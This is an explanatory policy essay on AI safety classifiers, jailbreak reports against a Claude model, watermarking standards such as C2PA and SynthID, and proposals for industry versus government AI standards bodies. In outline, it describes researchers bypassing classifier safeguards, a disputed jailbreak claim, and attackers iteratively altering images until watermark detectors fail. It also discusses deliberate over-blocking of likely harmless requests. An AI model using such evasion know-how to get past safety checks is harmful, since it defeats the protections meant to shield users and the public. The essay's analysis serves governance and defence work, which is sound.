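Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a classifier works. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, object that the safety claims for such classifiers rest only on red-teaming, which can show that the attacks people tried have failed but not that others would. They propose a mathematical check. They collect the classifier's internal representations of known harmful texts and draw a box around them, with lower and upper limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on each number. The lowest score anywhere in the box is

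$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)+b$$

If even that score passes the threshold, the classifier catches everything in the box. All three classifiers trained for the study failed the check. The failures may matter less than they seem to, because a box can include points that no real text would produce, and the researchers could not turn the points they found back into prompts. But the check requires the classifier's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on Anthropic's classifiers.

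One compromise is to let trusted outsiders test safeguards privately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's safeguards before and after an update and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has also promised to give the government new safeguards to test. Private testing keeps the classifiers away from attackers, but customers and rival developers still learn the result from the company that built the classifiers.

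Other developers can learn a good deal from a published method without getting the weights of the classifier that guards Claude or Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and includes the formulas for training the probe. Wu and Wei used that design on open models from other developers. Google DeepMind likewise presents its work on Gemini as a case study for other companies that want to use probes.

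Secrecy is harder to defend when it hides a safeguard's existence or its effect on answers. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users were notified if they triggered its cybersecurity or biology filters. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model also gave worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, but calls this other safeguard, which Anthropic described in the system card, the damaging part of the story. Anthropic revised the card two days after the launch, and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) notes that a previous version had described the "initial version" of the safeguard. Telling users about a filter reveals much less than publishing its weights, so the danger of attackers studying a copy doesn't justify keeping users unaware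 of the filter.

### The incentive to invest

A company has more reason to pay for a better classifier if it can keep the benefits. Suppose a classifier costs $30 million to build and would bring in $50 million in extra profit from customers who want a safer or less intrusive model, so the company builds it. If the company had to give the classifier to its rivals immediately, the extra profit might fall to $10 million, and it wouldn't build the classifier. Gal-Or and Ghose's model supports the opposite conclusion because customers in it reward firms for sharing, but those customers can see that the sharing happens.

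Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much a company can gain from its own safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for existing safeguards and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it sold a version with new safeguards to the public. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. TechSpot reports that Anthropic called the filters "the best product choice" for users and believed that only this degree of caution could justify a wider release.

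But customers can rarely tell how good a safeguard is. If only half of the customers in the example could recognise the better classifier, the extra profit would fall to $25 million and the company wouldn't build the classifier even if it could keep it secret. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. A bank choosing between AI suppliers would have struggled to tell who was right.

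Customers notice when a model refuses a harmless request, so competition pushes companies to reduce false alarms more reliably than it pushes them to catch more attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut the number of times Fable 5 handed biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could see that change for themselves, but they had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to know whether the new classifier still caught as many dangerous requests.

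Governments can give developers a stronger incentive to invest in safeguards. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back from June 26, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable until July 1. The prospect of losing almost three weeks of sales is a powerful incentive, even if customers can't judge the safeguards or every rival has the same classifier. But the penalty may not have matched the danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified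 for Amazon's researchers.

### Speed and fit

Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training a new classifier in about two weeks. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic could accept that tradeoff on its own, whereas competitors maintaining one classifier together would first have had to agree that every member's programmers should put up with the extra refusals. Anthropic took several weeks to improve its biology safeguards, rewriting the rules with advice from outside experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier.

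Companies also have good reasons to set different thresholds for blocking requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It could do this because a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker Claude model. A company without a fallback model would have to refuse outright, so it might choose a narrower margin.

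When Google DeepMind set the thresholds for its Gemini probes, it counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. It counted a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. A company that sells mainly to security researchers might want to give false alarms on security questions more weight.

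How people use a product also affects the design of its safety tools. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones because it averaged its score over the whole text. The design Google DeepMind selected looks for the most suspicious short stretch and missed only 3%. A service that accepts only short messages would have little need for that design. Google DeepMind also trained its probes partly on its own users' prompts, with personal information removed, and another company's users may ask for quite different things.

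None of this requires companies' classifiers to differ in every part. Two companies can run the same text classifier with different thresholds, and either can retrain its own copy without the other's agreement. A company benefits most from being able to act alone once it knows what to fix, and in June researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the bypass.

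## The case for common formats with separate tools

Once Anthropic knew how Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, it could train a new classifier without using any of Amazon's software. Supporters of common formats want competing developers to share information this way more often. Developers would agree on how to label a harmful request, how to write up a test or an incident, and how one company's program should query another's. They would still compete on the tools that use these formats. Cybersecurity firms already have similar standards, STIX for describing threat data and TAXII for exchanging it.

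A common format reduces the number of translators that companies need. If six companies each label harmful requests in their own way, they need 30 one-way translators to read all of one another's records. With a common format, each company needs one translator into it and one out of it, or 12 in total. Customers can also change suppliers more easily. Abbott (2026) argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that well-designed interoperability protocols often reduce lock-in and help new companies enter the market.

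### Who wants compatibility

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) explains why companies don't always want their products to work together, even when everyone else would benefit. In its model, a customer will pay up to $r+v(y)$ for a product, where $r$ is what the product is worth by itself and $v(y)$ is what a network of $y$ users adds. With two firms, $y$ counts both firms' customers if their products are compatible, and only each firm's own customers if they are not.

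When production costs nothing, firm $i$ sells

$$x_i=A+v(y_i)-z$$

where $A$ is the highest $r$ of any customer and $z$ is the two firms' total sales. The firm's price turns out to equal $x_i$ as well, so its profit is $x_i^2$. Suppose that $A$ is 5, and that a network of 2 users adds 4 to what each will pay, a network of 5 adds 7, and a network of 9 adds 8.5. If customers expect one firm to be large and the other small, the large one sells 5 units and the small one sells 2. If the products are compatible, each firm sells 4.5.

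| | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible products | 25 | 4 | 24.5 |
| Compatible products | 20.25 | 20.25 | 40.5 |

Compatibility adds 27.5 to the total, but the large firm loses 4.75 and will resist it. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would do more good than harm, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits. Farrell and Klemperer, reviewing the economics of switching costs and network effects, concluded that firms "probably seek incompatibility too often" and favoured public policy that encourages compatibility.

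The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many of the problems attributed to network effects. A company that owns a standard has a reason to bring others in and can offer them terms. Google has spread SynthID through partnerships, which fits that argument fairly well, although Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, still use their own marks.

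### Two kinds of lock-in

A company can get locked in to a supplier's safety service. Its engineers write software around the service's labels, its reviewers learn what the scores mean, and its records accumulate in the supplier's format. Suppose a better classifier would be worth an extra $200,000 over the life of a contract, but switching would cost $300,000. The company would stay with the worse one. If a shared output format cut that cost to $50,000, it would switch. A shared format would also make it easier to replace a supplier that closed down, as Discord had to when Twitter cut off Smyte's customers.

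A poor common format is harder to replace than a poor tool, because a company can change its own tools whenever it likes but cannot usefully change the format unless others do too. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied what happens when users must move to a new standard gradually. The first to move suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", where users stay on an old standard although they would be better off if they all moved.

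Suppose five companies use an old report format worth 10 to each of them, plus 2 for every other company that uses it, so each gets 18. A new format is worth 13, plus 2 for every other user. If all five switched, each would get 21. But the first company to switch would get only 13, and the second would get 15 when it could have 16 by staying. Only the third would gain from switching by itself. Unless two companies commit to switching first, all five stay with the old format.

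Users can also move to a new standard too readily. Once enough of them switch, the rest are stranded on a standard that few others use, and Farrell and Saloner show that this can create "excess momentum" towards the new standard even when the old one was better overall. So although a common format for safety data protects companies from their suppliers, it makes it more important to choose the format well and to have some way to change it.

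*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways industries reach a common standard. Companies can each adopt what they like and hope to converge, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or keep their separate systems and use converters. Detection of AI-made media has involved all four.

### C2PA and SynthID

C2PA, a standard negotiated in a cross-industry group, attaches a signed record to a file. The software or camera that makes an image records what made it and when, along with a hash of the image. It then signs the record with a private key that only the manufacturer or developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate and recompute the hash to check whether the image has been altered since. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a new signed entry describing an edit.

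The signature shows who vouched for the record, but a checker still has to decide whether to trust that signer. The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID as a second layer that can survive some of these changes.

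According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), SynthID puts its signal in the pixels of an image or video and in the frequencies of a sound file. Only software with the matching detector can find it.

A much simpler watermark shows why the detector has to match. Take an image of four grey pixels, each with a brightness of 100. Company A marks its images by adding the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), which gives (101, 99, 101, 99). Its detector multiplies each pixel by the same pattern and takes the average:

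$$\frac{101-99+101-99}{4}=1$$

An unmarked grey image would score 0. Company B uses the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), so its detector gives A's image a score of

$$\frac{101+99-101-99}{4}=0$$

B's detector can detect B's watermark but not A's. Pixel values in real photographs vary naturally, so real watermarks spread the signal over many pixels, and developers train them to survive cropping and compression.

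Company B could detect A's mark if A published its pattern, but then anyone could subtract the pattern from an AI-made image or add it to a real photograph. C2PA avoids this problem because the public certificate lets people check a signature but not forge one. Developers can therefore publish everything outsiders need to read C2PA records, but they have good reason to keep some of a watermark's workings secret. An attacker with access to a working detector can also keep altering an image until the detector stops finding the mark. Google's public detector has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software.

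### How far adoption had got by late 2026

SynthID began as Google's own system, and other developers later joined. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, the South Korean internet company Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. When the detector opened to the public in October, it covered Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple was coming soon.

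Companies that use the same watermark may still have separate checkers. OpenAI's tool reports only signals from OpenAI's products. During the summer, someone with a suspicious image might have had to try both Google's tool and OpenAI's, even though both companies used SynthID. Google's public detector has since removed that obstacle.

Other companies still have separate systems. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors available by the end of the summer. Meta uses a watermark called Content Seal, and ByteDance has a detector for content from TikTok, CapCut and its other products. Neither is a general detector, and both were previews.

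Detection quality also varies. GDN Online reported that Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's Muse Image model. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that heavy cropping could remove the signal. Rijo reports that Google DeepMind's researchers found that a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images after the worst alterations they tried, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. The two tests used different images and alterations, so they don't show whether SynthID is better than Content Seal, but DeepMind's comparison suggests that the choice of watermark makes a good deal of difference to detection.

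When a detector can read marks from more generators, finding no mark is stronger evidence that an image is not AI-made. Suppose that half the images a newsroom checks are AI-made, that 60% of those came from generators whose marks the detector can read, and that 90% of the marks survive. The detector then misses 46% of the AI-made images, and an image with no detected mark still has a 32% chance of being AI-made. If the detector could read marks from the generators that made 90% of the AI-made images, that chance would fall to 16%. It would not fall to zero, since a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark.

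C2PA has spread further across different kinds of product. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) announced C2PA checks in the Gemini app, with Search and Chrome to follow. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches C2PA records to photographs, and Meta planned to use such records to label camera pictures on Instagram. The common format allows this without the two companies sharing any detection software.

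### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Companies can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate.

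For images, audio and video, signatories generally must use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirements. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. Very short passages are exempt. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October.

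The code lets companies choose their own watermarks because no interoperability standard for them existed when the experts wrote it. It instead requires signatories to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027, which they can do in several ways. They can answer queries through a standard interface, so that a single website can pass an image to each company's detector. They can add a signpost to the content, a mark anyone can read that identifies the right detector. A group of companies can run a shared detector that any other signatory may join, or a company can propose another method that works equally well.

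A common interface or a signpost keeps the detectors separate, while a shared detector moves closer to pooling. Signposts have an advantage when there are many detectors. If each of the 103 signatories ran its own detector, each wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a given unmarked image would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{103}\approx9.8\%$$

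A signpost lets the checker consult one detector instead of all 103. A public signpost may be easier for an attacker to remove, but the code requires that it not weaken the other watermarks, so the checker could still try every detector.

By early December 2026, companies had a common format for signed metadata and a February deadline for connecting their watermark detectors. In July, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) still described Meta's public detector as a research demo. If companies meet the deadline, Meta will be able to keep Content Seal, and journalists will no longer need to know about it to check for its watermarks.

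### When harm categories don't match

Labeling images with signed metadata is fairly simple, because a company knows whether its own system made an image. Safety classifiers, however, have to sort messages into kinds of harm, and developers have categorized harm differently.

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, uses 12 hazard categories. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 uses 14, adding misuse of code interpreters to an earlier MLCommons list of 13 that had a separate category for elections. OpenAI's moderation service uses 13, several of which are subdivisions of others, and the first version of Google's ShieldGemma uses four. The table compares how these lists treat some common subjects.

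| Subject | AILuminate 1.0 | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse or threats against a person | No separate category | No separate category | Harassment; threatening harassment | Harassment |
| Help with violent crime | Violent crimes | Violent crimes | Violent illicit acts | Dangerous content |
| Suicide and self-harm | One category | One category | Three categories | Dangerous content |
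| Unqualified medical or legal advice | Specialized advice | Specialized advice | None | None |
| Defamation and privacy | Two categories | Two categories | None | None |

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a text telling his former wife that he knows her new address and that she will end up in hospital if she goes to the police. Under OpenAI's definitions, this fits "threatening harassment", which covers harassment that includes violence or serious harm towards someone. Llama Guard 3 has no such category. Its nearest is "violent crimes", which covers encouraging or enabling unlawful violence against people, so a translation between the two sets of categories would probably put the message there.

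If another company then translates the record back into OpenAI's categories, violent crimes would naturally become violent illicit acts, a category mainly for advice on how to commit them. The threat against a particular woman would then be grouped with instructions for making a bomb, and a team that looks for people in danger could miss it.

Mistakes like this also distort statistics. If a company has 1,000 records under violent crimes, of which 300 are threats and 700 are requests for instructions, the translator will file all 1,000 under violent illicit acts. A researcher who uses the translated data will find no threats and will overcount requests for instructions by 43%.

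Some information can't be translated from one tool's format to another's. Llama Guard 3's specialized advice category covers a chatbot telling someone to stop taking heart medication, but OpenAI's moderation list has no equivalent, so a translator must either drop the record or put it in a category where it doesn't belong. OpenAI's service also gives each category a score between 0 and 1, whereas Llama Guard 3 normally returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of category codes. A company can set a threshold that turns a score of 0.62 into "unsafe", but it can't recover the score from that label.

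A common format could avoid much of this loss by keeping the original label and score, along with the name and version of the list they came from. It could also describe the message in separate fields, which for the threat above might record that the harm is violence, the target is a particular person and the user wants a threatening message. Each company could then build its own categories from the fields. For a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy a developer gives it, the record would also need the relevant part of the policy, since readers can't interpret "violation" without it. The same questions about what to record apply to evaluation results and incident reports.

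### Freezing too early, or settling for too little

Critics of common formats worry that an industry will settle on one before it understands the problem. Massin makes a similar complaint about the EU, warning that it is adding regulatory complexity while technical solutions are still evolving. If the code had required every company to use the best watermark available in June 2026, that watermark might have been hard to replace with a better one, for the reasons Farrell and Saloner give.

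Companies could also standardize only what they all already do. A format limited to subjects on all four lists above would keep sexual content, hate and some broad category for dangerous acts, but omit defamation, privacy and specialized advice. A large company that doesn't want to be compatible has no reason to object to such a format, because it can claim to support the standard while keeping everything useful in its own system.

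Supporters reply that a format can change through new versions and optional extensions. If a new version only adds fields, and older software ignores fields it doesn't recognise, the first company to adopt it stays compatible with the rest. In the five-company example, that company would get 13 for the new format plus 8 from compatibility with the other four, or 21 instead of its current 18, so it would switch at once without any need for coordination.

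The EU code allows for change in much the same way. It encourages companies to add metadata, such as the name of the AI system and the kind of edit it made, to the basic record that content is AI-made. A company can replace the required marks with a new technique if it shows that the new one works at least as well. It can also retire a detector if the replacement can still read older marks. This last rule matters because images already in circulation will keep their old watermarks.

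Extensions bring back some fragmentation if every company uses its own for the most important information. A standards body can reduce this by moving widely used extensions into the next common version. Changing what an existing category means is harder. If a new version split violent crimes into threats and requests for instructions, someone would have to reread the original messages to sort the old records, and companies may have deleted those messages or be unable to share them. Starting with narrow categories is therefore safer, because they can be merged later without rereading any messages.

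Someone also has to decide when to issue a new version. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and may update it sooner if the technology changes. Two years is a long time in AI, where OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance all released public detectors within a few months of one another in 2026.

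## The case for public rather than industry control

In the EU, public authorities make the final decision on whether a company marks its AI-made images well enough. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority, which would write safety standards for companies like themselves. Supporters of public control agree that developers need common tests, common incident-reporting rules and auditors that everyone recognises, but they object to the companies running the organisation that judges them.

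In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the US Senate with groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Common Sense Media also signed, although it had advised OpenAI on the teen safety policies that ROOST hosts, so it evidently considered helping a company share a tool compatible with opposing company-made rules.

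In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argues that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. He wants the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies.

### Who sets the pass mark

Suppose the Standards Authority limits how often a standard set of attacks may succeed against a model. The attacks succeed 3%, 4% and 5% of the time against the founders' models, and 8% of the time against a smaller rival's. The founders all gain from a limit of 5%, because they pass and the rival fails. That limit leaves the public exposed if safety requires 1%, and it shuts out a harmless competitor if 10% would have been safe enough. This can happen even if the founders act in good faith, since a level they have all reached will probably look reasonable to them.

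Anthropic's draft AI bill shows that rules written by a company can look weak to outsiders. Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers when Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Congress was free to ignore Anthropic's draft, but the founders of an industry body could adopt their own rules without outside approval.

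Other critics suspect that AI companies want protection from competition. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, where a "moat" is whatever protects an established company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but they still want companies to hold safety talks and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides real leadership.

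A joint slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition if they persuaded the government to hold everyone to the same pace. If only the leading companies slowed down, their rivals could catch up.

### How a standard can exclude rivals

A safety test can cost a small developer as much as a large one. Even when every company pays the same, the bigger surprise is that the survivors can end up richer. Suppose $n$ companies sell similar models, and each makes a yearly profit before fixed costs, in millions of dollars, of

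$$\pi(n)=10\left(\frac{12}{n+1}\right)^2$$

which follows from the kind of competition that Katz and Shapiro assumed. Each company also has fixed costs of $35 million. With five companies, each makes $40 million and keeps $5 million. A standards body then introduces a certificate that costs every company $10 million a year. All five would now lose $5 million, so one leaves the market. The other four each make $57.6 million and keep $12.6 million, more than twice what they kept before, and customers pay 20% more.

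The test may still be worth having if it prevents a serious accident. A government could also keep the fifth company in business by paying for the test or by giving small developers lighter duties. The original FRONTIER Act took the second approach and based duties on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

A certificate can have these effects without being a legal requirement. If banks and government departments buy only certified models, a developer without a certificate loses those customers. A well-known company might keep some of them because of its reputation, but a start-up probably wouldn't.

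Approved auditors can become a bottleneck too. If a standards body approves four auditors and each can examine five models a year, companies can get at most 20 models certified a year. Large developers could book most of those places in advance, leaving a start-up to wait months to sell a finished model. Auditors also have less reason to be tough when the companies they examine control the body that approves them.

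Membership rules determine who can object to an industry body's decisions. A high fee or a research requirement can keep small developers out of the meetings where members choose the safety tests, even though those developers may still have to pass them.

OpenAI can ban an account, and Anthropic can run a probe beside Claude, but the developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can do neither when other people run the model on their own computers. A standard that required account bans or probes would therefore exclude every open model, including those too weak to help an attacker. A fairer standard would measure how much help an attacker can get from the model. A powerful open model could still fail, because users can remove its safeguards and make it dangerous.

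Much also depends on which models count as "frontier". Regulators can check fairly easily how much computing power a developer used in training, but a threshold based on that could miss a capable model trained using little computing power through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Test scores come closer to measuring what a model can do, but whoever chooses the tests then has considerable influence over which rivals' models count.

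### The proposed Standards Authority

The Standards Authority began as a plan for a government-backed body. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), rather than a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules.

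Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Vinh Nguyen and two co-authors warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that early design choices would decide whether such a body could work.

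The White House drafted an executive order but never set up the regulator. The most detailed public account is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of reporting by The Information. The order stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

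OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

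The planners want the Standards Authority to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some planners doubt it has the resources to keep up.

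The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. The planners also discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific advisers, they considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Some of these candidates would be independent of the three companies, but the list also shows how few people know this field well. METR tests developers' models, so Barnes could be advising on the qualifications for organisations like her own.

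The planners had not settled who could join. They didn't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but the standards could apply to those companies later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the Standards Authority would choose. Some people in the industry fear that this arrangement will create a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards. Three companies could both write the standards and decide when a competitor's model was capable enough to be subject to them.

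The planned Standards Authority would be weaker than FINRA, to which it has been compared. No law would make developers join, and no federal agency would approve its rules. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders had not set out any enforcement powers. A founder that disliked a ruling could leave. A small rival that thought a test unfair would have no agency to appeal to, and its customers might still insist on a certificate. The body could therefore hurt its founders' competitors without being able to restrain the founders.

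The three companies do not appear to have launched the Standards Authority by early December 2026.

### The public alternatives

CAISI is the obvious starting point for a public tester, because it has already examined Fable 5's safeguards. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that would give the federal government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

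The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. In late September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the federal standards body, so their companies may find voluntary promises more acceptable.

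A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control over models. It also asked its vice chair, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

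The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

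Hiring auditors lets AI companies bring in outsiders sooner than any new law could. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met its standards even if they were too low. The companies also have not agreed on a deadline for the audits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, before Congress or in draft, that would go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

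| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Government control over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
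| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Would set safety standards and could block a model that was unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in taking testing away from the companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "No industry gets to police itself". Government staff would test a model before the company used it internally and before it reached the public. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage during a company's own tests. Developers would pay civil penalties for violations and be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions.

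CAISI would also gain power over the pace of development. It could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. An industry body would struggle to enforce such a rule, because a company that broke it could gain a lead over the others.

The bills would also treat competitors differently than the Standards Authority would. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would still rely on private testers, so small developers could face high fees and long queues. But a government can subsidise tests, publish the reasons for its decisions and give companies a way to challenge them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, although this will depend on the final text.

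Public control also has dangers. The US government may have overreacted when it forced Fable 5 off the market in June. A regulator with permanent licensing power could make such mistakes more often, or a president could use that power to punish a company he disliked. Spreading power among several public bodies would reduce this risk. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could keep their own rules if federal enforcement became lax.

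### The industry's reply

The companies' first argument is that they know their own systems best. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, largely accepts this. The law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Companies' expertise is a good reason to have them help design a test, but it doesn't follow that they should decide who has passed.

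A government also needs experts to check the work, and it has to compete with the companies for them. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. CAISI can't take over testing from the companies unless it can pay for enough staff and computing power.

Speed is a stronger point for the industry. Anthropic responded to Amazon's report about Fable 5 with a new classifier in about two weeks. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Singer and colleagues warn that rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed.

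Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), who argue for regulating AI as a concentrated industry, reply that important parts of the industry are stable enough to regulate despite continuing technical change. They also expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Their argument is about market structure, so it supports lasting rules on who may join a standards body better than it supports a fixed list of safety tests. A law could set the membership and appeal rules and leave CAISI to update the tests.

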